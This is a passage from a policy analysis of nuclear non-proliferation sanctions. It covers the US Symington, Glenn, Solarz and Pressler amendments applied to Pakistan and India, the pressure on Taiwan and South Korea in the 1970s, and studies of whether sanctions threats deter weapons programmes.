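A year without uranium produced two agreements with Europe and Japan, after two years of requests had produced none. The same method failed with India because India had much more to give up. Germany and Japan had already renounced nuclear weapons and lost little by repeating the promise in stricter terms, whereas full inspection would have ended India's freedom to build a bomb. Retroactive conditions are easiest to impose on the buyers that least need them, though they still have some use there because an explicit promise removes the excuse that India had in 1974. A supplier should not expect them to stop a buyer that already has a weapons programme and the means to continue it.

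## US sanctions on Pakistan and India, 1979 to 2001

In April 1979, while Washington and Delhi were still arguing over fuel for Tarapur, the United States suspended all aid to Pakistan except food. Pakistan was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, and a 1976 law barred aid to countries that acquired enrichment technology without international inspection. Presidents then waived that law, and others like it, for most of the 1980s, and Pakistan went on to develop nuclear weapons. In 1998 both India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, even though a different law penalized such tests and gave the president no power to waive the penalty.

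The United States had little nuclear trade with Pakistan to cut off, so these laws mostly withheld aid, arms and credit. A country can usually replace money more easily than reactor fuel, so the episode is limited evidence about the effects of cutting off other supplies.

### The four amendments

Four amendments, each named after a sponsor in Congress, governed US dealings with Pakistan and India. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010) and the U.S. Code's *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices* set out their terms. Under all four, the president makes the finding on which sanctions depend.

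| Amendment | Trigger | Penalty | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | A country supplies or receives enrichment technology without the required inspection | No economic or military aid | The president certifies that ending aid would seriously harm vital US interests, and has assurances that the country will not develop nuclear weapons |
| Glenn (1977, stiffened in 1981 and 1994) | A country without recognised nuclear weapons explodes or receives a nuclear device, or another country gives it one | No aid, arms, government credit, bank loans to the government or sensitive exports; US opposition to international loans | None, unless Congress passes a resolution allowing one |
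| Solarz (1985) | A country without recognised nuclear weapons, or its agent, illegally exports goods from the US that would significantly help it make a bomb, or tries to | No economic or military aid | The president certifies that ending aid would seriously prejudice non-proliferation aims or endanger national security |
| Pressler (1985) | The president does not certify, each year, that Pakistan has no nuclear device and that aid will significantly reduce the risk of its getting one | No military and little economic aid to Pakistan | None until 1998 |

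The Glenn Amendment also has a clause on reprocessing technology, with the same waiver as the Solarz Amendment. Its penalties for nuclear detonations have exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid, which became important in 1998.

Under the Symington Amendment, aid continued until a president found a breach, so an administration that wanted to avoid the penalty could put off the finding. The Pressler Amendment reversed this default. It stopped aid to Pakistan unless the president certified that the country did not have a nuclear bomb, so a president could not keep aid going by delaying.

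### Pakistan's waivers

The 1979 suspension cost Pakistan less than $100 million, and other allies made up for the loss, according to *Pakistan* (Brilliant, 1989), a legal study of how the United States applied these laws. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and Pakistan at the Crossroads* says that the Pakistanis took the suspension "in stride". Work at Kahuta continued. In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main supply route to the guerrillas fighting the Soviet army.

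President Reagan wanted to resume aid but could not use the Symington Amendment's waiver, because he had no reliable assurance that Pakistan was not developing a bomb. So in 1981 Congress gave him a separate power to waive the amendment for Pakistan until September 1987. It also approved $3.2 billion in aid over six years. Pakistan had kept its enrichment plant, yet it would now get more than $500 million a year, several times the aid it had lost. In February 1982 Reagan also waived the Glenn Amendment's reprocessing clause, since Pakistan had apparently bought reprocessing equipment in secret.

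In the same year, Congress removed the president's power to waive the penalty for a nuclear explosion. Glenn had proposed this for India and Pakistan, and Rydell recounts that he told the Senate that if it could not draw the line at a detonation, it could never draw one anywhere. The Senate agreed by 51 votes to 45, then accepted Senator Jesse Helms's proposal to apply the stricter rule to every country without recognised nuclear weapons. Pakistan could still expect presidents to excuse enrichment, but they no longer had the power to excuse a test.

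Reagan tried to add a limit between the two. In September 1984 he wrote to General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, warning of grave consequences if Kahuta enriched uranium beyond 5%. Uranium at that level cannot make a bomb, which takes about 90%, but about three-quarters of the work is done by then because enrichment gets easier as it proceeds. Zia promised to stay below the limit.

In the summer of 1984, American agents arrested three Pakistanis for trying to smuggle out electronic switches of a kind used to detonate nuclear weapons. Congress responded in 1985 with the Solarz and Pressler amendments. It had earlier shown little support for a stricter proposal to end aid if Pakistan was even developing a bomb. By 1986 American officials believed that Pakistan had the technology and materials for its first weapon. Reagan still certified under the Pressler amendment that Pakistan did not have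 a nuclear device, and his administration offered it another six years of aid, worth $4.02 billion.

### The Pervez case

On 10 July 1987 American authorities arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian, in Philadelphia. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Agrees to Continued Aid to Pakistan* reported that he had tried to buy 25 tons of maraging steel, an alloy strong enough for the fast-spinning centrifuges that enrich uranium. He also wanted beryllium, a metal used to start the chain reaction in a bomb, and had offered a customs official a bribe for an export licence.

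The Solarz Amendment was written for a case like this. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) show how officials tried to apply it. Six days after the arrest, Norman Wulf, a lawyer at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went through the elements of the offence. He thought the evidence supported all four: that the steel was for making nuclear weapons, that it would contribute significantly to making them, that Pervez had attempted an illegal export, and that he was acting for his government.

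State Department lawyers wanted to see documents that Canada had seized and to hear the recordings of Pervez talking to undercover agents. They and the Justice Department also argued that the president could wait for the trial, because a finding against Pakistan might prejudice the jury. Stephen Solarz, the congressman who had written the amendment, replied that Congress had meant the president to act on the balance of the evidence. Both arguments have some merit, because a court should decide whether a smuggler is guilty, but a government that wants to keep its ally can easily use the trial as an excuse to delay.

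In August, Under-Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed off the charge and said the Americans would have to accept his word. He promised to stop illegal purchases and asked for a list of illegal goods.

The jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts on 17 December. Twelve days later, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the purchasing network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". On 15 January 1988, the White House announced that Reagan had waived both the Symington and Solarz amendments (Reagan Library, 1988). It said that a cut-off would harm American strategic interests, destabilise South Asia and probably do nothing for non-proliferation. Pakistan had promised to tighten its purchasing procedures. The Solarz waiver covered only what had already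 happened, so another illegal purchase would need another waiver.

The History and Public Policy Program's *Presidential Determination No. 88-5 of January 15, 1988* (1988) describes Reagan as invoking the Solarz Amendment and then waiving it, though some accounts say he refused to invoke it. The trigger did work, since one attempted purchase led to a finding of breach within about six months. The administration withheld $340 million of aid until the day of the waiver, but the penalty in the law was never imposed.

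The Pressler Amendment had no waiver, so the pressure was to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive. In October 1987 officials told Congress that President Reagan could not certify this with complete reliability, but he certified it on 17 December, the day of the Pervez verdict. Clinton later complained of this pressure to fudge. Reagan's statement may still have been accurate, because the law covered only whether Pakistan possessed a device, and Pakistani officials had been careful to distinguish a device from its parts.

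Reagan had other choices. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted him to invoke the Solarz Amendment and offer a waiver only if Pakistan stopped its illegal buying and accepted checks on its enrichment. Wulf suggested holding back particular weapons, such as radar aircraft, until enrichment fell. Representative James Leach also favoured a partial cut in aid, and correctly warned that the all-or-nothing penalty made a waiver "virtually inevitable". These proposals would still have risked Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, but less than a full cut-off, and would have given Zia something definite to lose.

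### The end of aid in 1990

In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush could not make the Pressler certification, and most aid to Pakistan stopped. The last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before. Wulf had predicted in 1987 that the US-Pakistan relationship would not outlast the war unless Pakistan showed nuclear restraint.

The annual certification therefore cut off aid when the waivable laws had not, but only after Pakistan had done most of its work on the bomb. Rydell counts eight times since 1980 that Congress authorised waivers for Pakistan alone, followed by more than $5 billion in aid. He points out that Pakistan made its greatest nuclear advances while that aid was at its highest. This does not show that Pakistan would have stopped without the money, since it had kept going after 1979. But the waivers made the work cheaper and gave Pakistan a decade of practice at passing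 limits without losing aid.

Spread evenly, the 1986 package would have been worth $670 million a year, so halting it about halfway through cost Pakistan roughly $2 billion. The cut-off also stopped delivery of 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already bought. Pakistan was not fully compensated until December 1998, when Clinton agreed to a settlement of about $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods. In 1995 Congress exempted most economic aid from the ban but left the military part in place.

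### The tests of May 1998

India exploded what it said were three devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Clinton imposed the Glenn Amendment penalties on India on 13 May. He could have delayed them for up to thirty days of congressional session by certifying that immediate sanctions would harm national security, but he did not. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May, and Clinton imposed the penalties on Pakistan the day of the sixth test.

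The automatic mechanism worked well because the trigger was a visible act, nobody disputed that it had occurred, and the president could not waive the penalties. But the law did not specify how the penalties would end. Brookings' *Crisis in South Asia*, written that year, observed that diplomacy would have to supply the missing "exit strategy".

Congress began easing the sanctions within two months of the May 1998 nuclear tests by exempting farm credits, as wheat growers had demanded. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat. According to Robert Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat*, published by the Arms Control Association, the Senate approved the exemption 98–0, and American farmers then won the Pakistani wheat contract. The exemption for credits was temporary, but the same law permanently exempted medicines, medical equipment and fertiliser.

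The Senate's first draft had also let the president waive other penalties, but Glenn blocked that part by threatening a filibuster. Days later, while he was away training for a space shuttle flight, the Senate passed an amendment by Sam Brownback of Kansas that let the president waive most of the penalties for a year. The waiver did not cover arms sales, military aid or exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Clinton used the new power on 1 December, and the waiver ran out on 21 October 1999 (Congressional Research Service, 1999).

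The Clinton administration had asked India and Pakistan to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, stop making material for bombs, limit their missiles, tighten export controls and hold talks with each other. When the White House announced the sanctions waiver, it cited a halt to testing, promises to move towards the treaty and better export controls, and participation in talks on bomb material. Neither country had ratified the treaty or stopped producing bomb material. The United States gave up much of its leverage for promises, but it could not have kept the sanctions in place for long because American exporters were losing business and few allies had joined in.

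In October 1999 Congress approved a second Brownback amendment, which allowed waivers with no time limit and extended them to arms and dual-use exports if the president certified that the restrictions were against the national security interest. The waivers also applied to sanctions under the Symington and Pressler amendments. Pakistan's army had seized power a day or two before the votes, but only one member of Congress spoke up to question helping Pakistan then. Seventeen months after its nuclear tests, Pakistan had better legal prospects in Washington than at any time since 1990.

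The U.S. Code lists five presidential waivers under this law between October 1999 and September 2001. President George W. Bush signed the last one on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when the United States once again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. It lifted the remaining test-related penalties on both countries. The penalties, the most severe in American non-proliferation law, had lasted three years and four months, though they were gradually eased during that time.

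### What the penalties cost India and Pakistan

India lost very little aid. It was due to receive $54.3 million in development assistance in 1998, of which $36.3 million went to exempt work such as child health. Food aid of about $92 million a year also continued. The Arms Control Association puts the loss at $12 million of direct aid, $9 million of housing loan guarantees and $4–5 million left over from earlier years. The total of about $25 million was small compared with India's economy of some $400 billion a year.

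American opposition to international loans could have done far more damage, but officials interpreted the humanitarian exception broadly. In June 1998, according to Rydell, the administration reportedly endorsed a $543 million World Bank loan to India as chiefly humanitarian. The ban on dual-use exports was also narrower in practice than on paper. The rules took six months to write and prohibited outright only goods controlled for nuclear or missile reasons.

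The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that Japan and several European countries suspended loans or grants, but Britain refused to impose sanctions, largely because of its economic interests.

Pakistan was much more exposed to sanctions than India because it was poorer and depended on foreign lenders. Yet it had little American aid left to lose after 1990, and the United States backed its request to the International Monetary Fund. In November 1998 the Fund announced a rescue worth over $5.5 billion. Washington limited its pressure because it feared that a bankrupt Pakistan might collapse or sell its nuclear technology.

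The losses in private investment may have been larger. Highsmith (2023) writes in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* that both economies suffered significantly, partly because foreign investors stayed away well after the sanctions ended. Highsmith worked on the 1998 sanctions as a State Department lawyer, but gives no figures. The effect of the sanctions would be hard to separate from the effects of the Asian financial crisis and investors' fear of a nuclear war.

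### Why the threat did not deter

Years of waivers may have made American threats hard to believe. This would explain Pakistan's behaviour in the 1980s, when each time the United States set a new limit, Pakistan had evidence that it would overlook breaches of the last one. It explains the 1998 nuclear tests less well, because the waivers had all concerned enrichment, reprocessing and illegal purchases, while the law on nuclear explosions had allowed no waivers since 1981. By 1998 Pakistan had also lived under the Pressler cut-off for nearly eight years.

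Pakistan is even less likely than India to have doubted that the penalties would be applied, because India tested first. For fifteen days before its own first test, Pakistan could see the US penalizing India, and Congress had not yet relaxed any of the penalties. In the formula for deterrence, the chance of detection and the chance that the supplier would apply the penalty were both close to 1. Pakistan still tested, despite Clinton's appeal to Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif not to respond in kind.

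India's decision is harder to interpret because no country had triggered the detonation penalty before, and India had seen the United States keep sending fuel to Tarapur after 1974. But India had taken foreign pressure seriously in the past. Rydell quotes former Indian president Ramaswamy Venkataraman, who said that preparations for a test were complete in 1983, when he was defence minister, but that India shelved it "because of international pressure". He said the same thing happened in 1995. He did not single out American sanctions, so his account is better evidence that outside pressure in general can deter tests than that an automatic penalty can.

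A weaker version of the first explanation remains possible, in which both governments believed the penalties would come but expected them to be brief. Pakistan had seen the United States reverse the 1979 suspension within three years because of a strategic emergency. Congress can always change the law, so the loss a country expects depends on how long it thinks Congress will keep the penalties in place. A country that foresaw the wheat exemption and the Brownback amendments would have expected quite a small loss.

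The other explanation is that both states wanted the bomb more than they feared any penalty. Pakistan had fought three wars with India, which had larger forces. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led Pakistan in the 1970s, had said that his country would match an Indian bomb even if that meant "eating grass". India worried about China as well as Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* quotes India's defence minister calling China "potential threat No. 1" a week before the tests.

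International rules may even have encouraged India to test sooner. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* describes India's nuclear establishment as feeling hemmed in. Governments had extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995, a treaty banning tests had followed, and Indian officials expected another treaty on bomb material. A state that thinks it is losing its chance to test gains more by testing now, which raises G in the formula whatever the penalty.

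It is difficult to establish what the leaders of 1998 expected, since most of their public statements came afterwards, when they had reason to look unmoved. India's government said on the day of its first tests that it would consider accepting parts of the test-ban treaty. On 13 May it declared the series finished, and by the end of the month it had offered to make its moratorium legally binding. The government seems to have expected trouble and had a concession ready, although these steps do not show how much trouble it foresaw. Sharif said in December that Pakistan would not sign the treaty under "coercion and pressure", and wanted the sanctions lifted first. He too seems to have treated the sanctions as something to bargain over.

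The second explanation fits the tests better if "any penalty" is narrowed to "the penalty India faced". The United States never used its full economic weight, and India's two postponements suggest that its resolve had limits. A heavier and longer penalty than the Glenn Amendment's, imposed by more countries, might have changed India's decision.

Rydell objects to judging the law by these two failures. He wrote in 1999 that only two countries had set off the penalty in the eighteen years since it became mandatory, and that nobody repeals the law against murder because murders still happen. He also credits sanctions with helping to prevent more tests. However, India said its test series was over on the same day the penalties began. India had technical reasons to continue, including seismic evidence that its hydrogen bomb had fallen short, so political pressure may well have played some part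 in its decision to stop. Rydell's point about countries that never tested is stronger, since India and Pakistan were unusually determined. Nicholas Miller's statistical study finds that the threat of sanctions is most effective before a country has started a weapons programme.

### The laws today

The strict rule on nuclear explosions is still in force. Highsmith says it is known as a "death sentence" because it is so broad and has no waiver. If an American ally tested a nuclear weapon, the president could not lift any of the penalties until Congress passed a new law. A 1994 law, which also has no waiver, bans government arms sales to any country that materially breaches its nuclear commitments to the United States. The president can still waive the penalties for trade in enrichment or reprocessing technology and for illegal exports from the United States.

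Highsmith argues that a president with reliable evidence of a breach must make a finding. He also notes that when a country receives no American aid, presidents often treat an aid ban as applying without making a finding. Most allies receive no such aid, so the laws that a president can waive would have little effect on them.

The detonation law's ban on sensitive exports relies on powers in a section of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018. As of November 2025, the detonation law still cited that section, so a president would probably have to use other export powers to impose the ban.

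Congress has kept adding exceptions, including one for money to conserve rhinoceroses, tigers, Asian elephants and great apes. In 2008, two years after North Korea's first test, it let the president waive some of the penalties for five years to help pay for disarmament there, but the waiver could not cover any new test. The 1999 law for India and Pakistan is similarly limited. If either country explodes another nuclear device, its waivers end, and the president cannot grant new ones under that law.

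## Taiwan and South Korea: whether the expectation of a cut-off deters

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons even though the penalties were nearly certain. Successful threats are harder to identify because they leave no test to study. Taiwan and South Korea are the best-documented cases in which a threat may have worked. Both worked towards a bomb in the 1970s while relying on the United States for protection and nuclear technology, and both backed down when American officials put that support in doubt. The United States did not rely on an automatic cut-off in either case.

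### South Korea's French plant

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea, had reason to doubt that the United States would keep defending his country. The Americans had withdrawn an army division from South Korea in 1971, and their ally South Vietnam collapsed in April 1975. Two months later Park told the Washington Post, in an interview quoted in *Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, that South Korea would have to develop its own weapons if it lost American nuclear protection.

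South Korea had already begun work on a bomb. Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, according to a report for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017). American intelligence thought South Korea could build a device by 1980. To get plutonium, the country was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

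In July 1975 a White House staff paper, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, proposed warning South Korea that buying the reprocessing plant could endanger American nuclear assistance, especially a pending loan for Kori-2, its second American-built power reactor. South Korea's acting foreign minister refused to cancel the purchase and instead offered American inspectors extra access to the plant. Officials then drafted a more specific warning, which the National Security Archive has published. If the purchase went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2 and refuse permission to reprocess American fuel. Without that permission, the plant would have lost much of its purpose.

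The threat was believable partly because Congress was already uneasy. Two members had agreed to postpone hearings on the loan but still worried about South Korea's intentions, according to a State Department cable. The first American fuel for Kori-1 was also waiting for an export licence. In a later memorandum, Lodal and Elliott gave Kissinger the option of dropping the matter and relying on South Korea's treaty promises, international inspection and the suppliers' own controls. He chose to keep pressing, although officials worried about damaging the alliance.

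South Korea cancelled the plant in 1976, giving up its most direct route to plutonium. It kept its reactors, its access to American credit and its alliance with the United States. In 1979 its electricity company was applying for American credit to build two more reactors, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Loan Application for Korea Nuclear Units 7&8* (2012).

American pressure succeeded with help from Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, and from the French government, as History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports. Because both countries sided with the United States, Park could not simply turn to another supplier, as India later did for Tarapur's fuel.

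### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan had similar fears. President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and the Taiwanese government could not tell how long American protection would last. That November, American intelligence judged that Taiwan meant to acquire the ability to build and test a nuclear device, though it would probably stop short of doing so. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) includes the estimate. Taiwan had bought a research reactor from Canada of the same model as CIRUS, which could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. It also bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974, according to research by David Albright and Corey Gay reported in the Taipei Times (1999).

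Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence, arms and power reactors. In November 1973 a visiting American team warned that nuclear cooperation would be at risk unless Taiwan removed all ambiguity about its plans. Burr's documents record five rounds of American discoveries and Taiwanese promises over the next fifteen years, starting with that visit.

| Year | What American officials learned | What Taiwan agreed to |
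|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant | To drop the purchase |
| 1976 | Its nuclear research institute was secretly seeking reprocessing technology | To stop all activities related to reprocessing |
| 1977 | Inspectors found suspicious work at the institute | To redirect its research towards electricity |
| 1978 | There were signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme | A fuller pledge not to develop any nuclear device |
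| 1988 | The institute had a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material | To dismantle the hot cell and shut the research reactor |

Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained in the 1970s that Washington treated Taiwan in a way that few other countries would tolerate, but he had little choice because Taiwan depended on the United States. That dependence did not make his promises reliable, and the United States had to keep checking them. The Central Intelligence Agency recruited agents inside the research institute. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared with his family. American officials visited soon afterwards and found the hot cell. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium.

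After each discovery following 1973, the United States demanded a correction and more access rather than treating the discovery as a breach and ending supply. This let Taiwan try again, but each attempt ended before Taiwan had material for a bomb. A full cut-off in 1977 would have punished Taiwan more heavily and might have ended American inspectors' access to the institute. The United States could be patient because detection was good and reprocessing takes time.

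### Miller's study of American threats

Taiwan and South Korea alone cannot show that threats deter in general. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) asked whether countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to start weapons programmes once its threats became credible. He used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a separate list of American sanctions episodes, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. He thinks the threats became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed the mandatory sanctions laws and the United States began using sanctions regularly.

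Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, counts a country's trade with the United States, the American economic and military aid it receives, and the American troops stationed there as forms of dependence. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) reviews the book and includes Miller's reply.

Miller found that dependent countries were less likely to seek nuclear weapons after the change. Among all countries, nearly a dozen started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from around 2014. Miller says in the roundtable that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s.

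Sanctions that the United States actually imposed on existing programmes have a much worse record, succeeding in 3 of 22 cases (about 14%). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002.

### Why successful threats make penalties look useless

Miller explains both results by a selection effect. A government that depends on the United States and expects to be punished does not start a programme, so the United States never has to punish it. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that have little to lose or want the bomb very strongly, and they have already allowed for the penalty by the time it comes.

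Suppose 20 governments would each gain 10 from a bomb. If the United States punished them, the 16 that depend on it would lose 40 each, and the other 4, which have few American ties, would lose 8 each. The United States detects half of all programmes, and the governments initially think there is only a 20% chance that it will punish a programme it detects. A dependent government therefore expects to lose 0.5 × 0.2 × 40 = 4, which is less than it would gain, and the others expect to lose even less, so all 20 start programmes. The United States then unexpectedly punishes all 10 governments that it catches. The 8 dependent ones give up, because they would lose 40 to gain 10, and the other 2 continue. Sanctions have stopped 80% of the programmes they were used against, but 12 of the 20 survive, including the 10 that the United States did not detect.

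Now suppose the governments put the chance of punishment at 90%. The expected loss for the dependent governments rises to 18, and none of them starts a programme. The other 4 expect to lose 3.6 and go ahead. The United States catches 2 of them, and its sanctions stop neither. The success rate of sanctions drops from 80% to zero, even though the number of programmes falls from 20 to 4.

This also explains why pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan after they had begun nuclear weapons programs. They started before Congress passed the sanctions laws, so they underestimated the risk. In the roundtable, Matthew Fuhrmann describes a second kind of surprise, in which the government expects a penalty but gets a heavier one, perhaps because other countries join in. He uses this to explain why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down.

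The low success rate is therefore weak evidence against sanctions. It doesn't support them either, because a threat that deterred nobody could produce the same 3 in 22. Miller's argument depends on which countries stopped starting programmes, and when.

### Other explanations

The NPT also came into force in 1970, and the main exporters began coordinating their nuclear sales after India's test. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's before-and-after comparison may attribute some of the treaty's effect to American law. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the sanctions laws did not. When he controls for whether each country had ratified the treaty, dependence still makes a programme less likely, and so does ratification. He also asks why export controls would have restrained only America's friends,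 when the Soviet Union also belonged to the exporters' group.

One possible explanation for the fall in new nuclear weapons programmes among America's allies is that they felt safe. Troops stationed in a country give the United States something to withdraw, but they also protect the country, so one with many American troops may need a bomb less. This cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes while they had American security guarantees. According to *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017), Japan did too, to some degree. But South Korea and Taiwan also feared that their guarantees were weakening. If allies became more confident of American protection in the 1980s, that would have reduced the number of new programmes even without the threat of a cut-off.

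Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* examines American efforts in four cases, including South Korea's, and concludes that deeper trends usually influence a country's decision to forgo fuel-making more than pressure from Washington does. One such trend in South Korea was its growing need for foreign reactors and credit. American officials threatened to withhold both, so the effect of the trend is hard to separate from the effect of the threat.

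There is also little direct evidence of what the targeted governments believed. Another reviewer in the roundtable, Julia Macdonald, objects that Miller often infers from a government's compliance that it believed the threat. Taiwan might have believed the threat and continued its nuclear work anyway, because it expected the United States to abandon it regardless or thought it could hide the work. Miller agrees that more records from inside these governments would have improved the book, and cites closed archives and language barriers as obstacles.

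The numbers are also small. If there have been only two new programmes since 1980, a third would raise the rate by half, and scholars disagree about what to count. Kaplow notes that several rival lists of nuclear weapons programmes are in use. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reports a dispute over whether Argentina, which is on his own list, ever intended to build a bomb. The case for deterrence is still fairly good, because the decline was large and happened mainly among the countries most exposed to American pressure, but we cannot tell precisely from this evidence how much of the decline the threats caused.

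### A credible threat or an automatic one

Even if Miller is right, his findings do not show that the penalty has to be automatic. He thinks either legislation or the actual use of sanctions can make a threat credible, but the United States began both at about the same time, so his data cannot easily separate their effects. South Korea cancelled its plant in January 1976, before Congress passed the first of the mandatory laws, and it did so under a threat that officials could have dropped at any time.

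Pakistan's waivers offer a rough test. From 1981 everyone could see that the United States would waive the penalty for a useful ally. If dependent governments had held back only because they thought the penalty was automatic, some should have started programmes in the 1980s. Taiwan's hot cell may be an example, though Taiwan had also risked angering the United States before the waivers. By Miller's account, no other firmly aligned country began a programme. These countries may have seen Pakistan as an exception justified only by the war in Afghanistan. The simpler explanation is that they feared losing American support in general and paid less attention to the wording of the laws.

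In the roundtable, Jayita Sarkar is more sceptical. She cites the waivers and the fuel that Carter sent to India, and argues that a policy with so many exceptions was never really universal and that the sanctions laws mainly calmed critics in Congress. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but points out that before 1964 the United States rarely threatened anyone over nuclear weapons, and had even considered helping France. The South Korean and Taiwanese records support him on this point, since American officials used the threat of lost support to obtain concessions.

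Miller's measure of dependence also covers much more than nuclear supply. A country that could lose aid, trade and military protection has far more at stake than one that could lose only reactor fuel. His 2017 article gives some reason to think that fuel matters as well. At the time, thirty-one countries had nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A joint cut-off by those suppliers would therefore be hard to escape. A cut-off by the United States alone would do less harm now than it would have in 1975 because, as Miller (2024) notes, the American share of the nuclear market has shrunk.

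### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004, nearly thirty years after it gave up the French plant, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without declaring the work. It disclosed this while preparing its first report under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and that South Korea had brought into force that February. It had also acknowledged separating plutonium in 1982, but only after inspectors had found traces of it.

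The experiments produced tiny amounts of nuclear material. The IAEA's director general reported in November that the laser experiments had produced about 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to 10% on average and to as much as 77% in places. The 1982 experiment had produced about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than 1/11,000 of the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

The IAEA board closed its discussion with a statement by its chair, without formally finding South Korea in non-compliance. The statement noted that the quantities were small, that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated. These are good reasons for a mild penalty, but they have less bearing on whether South Korea had broken its inspection agreement, which required it to declare the material whatever the quantity. Goldschmidt attributes the decision to the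 talks on North Korea, which would explain why the reasons in the statement fit it poorly.

Suppliers kept selling to South Korea, which got roughly two-fifths of its electricity from nuclear power. President Bush made no finding of a material violation, so section 129 did not stop American exports. A rule that cut off supply for any undeclared experiment would have threatened South Korea's reactor fuel because of work involving less than a gram of plutonium.

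Kaplow's work helps to explain why governments were lenient. He argues that they judge a violator partly by the agreements it has joined. They take a good record as a sign that mild pressure will correct the violation, and that the country would be less dangerous if the violation continued. This differs from the usual legal view that breaking a promise is worse than never making one. His data support the argument for countries with weapons programmes between 1957 and 2001. They don't cover South Korea in 2004, because the date is too late and nobody showed that its experiments belonged to a weapons programme. But South Korea had just accepted the strictest form of inspection available, so by his reasoning other governments had grounds to be lenient.

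Kaplow also expects governments to be gentler with violators whose treaty records resemble their own. That is harder to defend as good judgement, since it may amount to trusting one's friends. A violator's alliances can also matter. LSE's *The US is more likely to impose sanctions* reports that between 1950 and 2005 the United States imposed sanctions 44% of the time when a country with no allies, or only very poor ones, resisted an American threat. The figure fell towards zero for countries with richer allies.

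Egypt also escaped a finding of non-compliance, although it had not accepted the Additional Protocol. Kaplow's reasoning would predict harsher treatment for Egypt, so the treaty record cannot explain both decisions. The small scale of the work might explain both, but so might the good relations that Egypt and South Korea had with the United States. Libya and Iran, which the board did find in non-compliance, had much larger programmes and worse relations with Washington, so their cases do not show which explanation is right.

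Continuing to supply South Korea was proportionate. It had stopped the work, opened its laboratories and was far from building a bomb, and a cut-off would have done great harm for little gain. A cut-off also carried a diplomatic risk. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) argues that coercing a fellow democracy can lead it and other allies to hedge against the country applying the pressure.

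The board's failure to make a formal finding against South Korea is harder to justify and looks more like favouritism. The board could have treated South Korea as it had treated Libya eight months earlier, recording the breach without asking for punishment and leaving the fuel contracts alone. By making no finding, it gave Iran, whose own undeclared work was before the same meeting, an example of unequal treatment to cite. The mandatory American law may have added to the reluctance, since a formal finding by the board would have made it harder for the American president to avoid making one.

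## The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules and its 2008 exemption for India

In June 2005, seven months after the IAEA board closed South Korea's case without a finding of noncompliance, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to support suspending supplies to any country that the board did find in noncompliance. Each government would still decide for itself whether to suspend them. Three years later the group reopened nuclear trade with India. Six members tried and failed to add a condition that would end the trade automatically if India tested another nuclear weapon.

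### The Group and its 1992 condition

Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975, in response to India's nuclear test the year before. They published export guidelines in 1978 and then did little together until 1991, according to the Group's history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments, no secretariat and no general budget. It decides by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own laws and makes its own decision on every export licence. The Group posts changes to the guidelines on its website every year and sends them to the IAEA for official publication every three years. Members may wait for the official version, so a new rule can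 take effect at different times in different countries, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* page.

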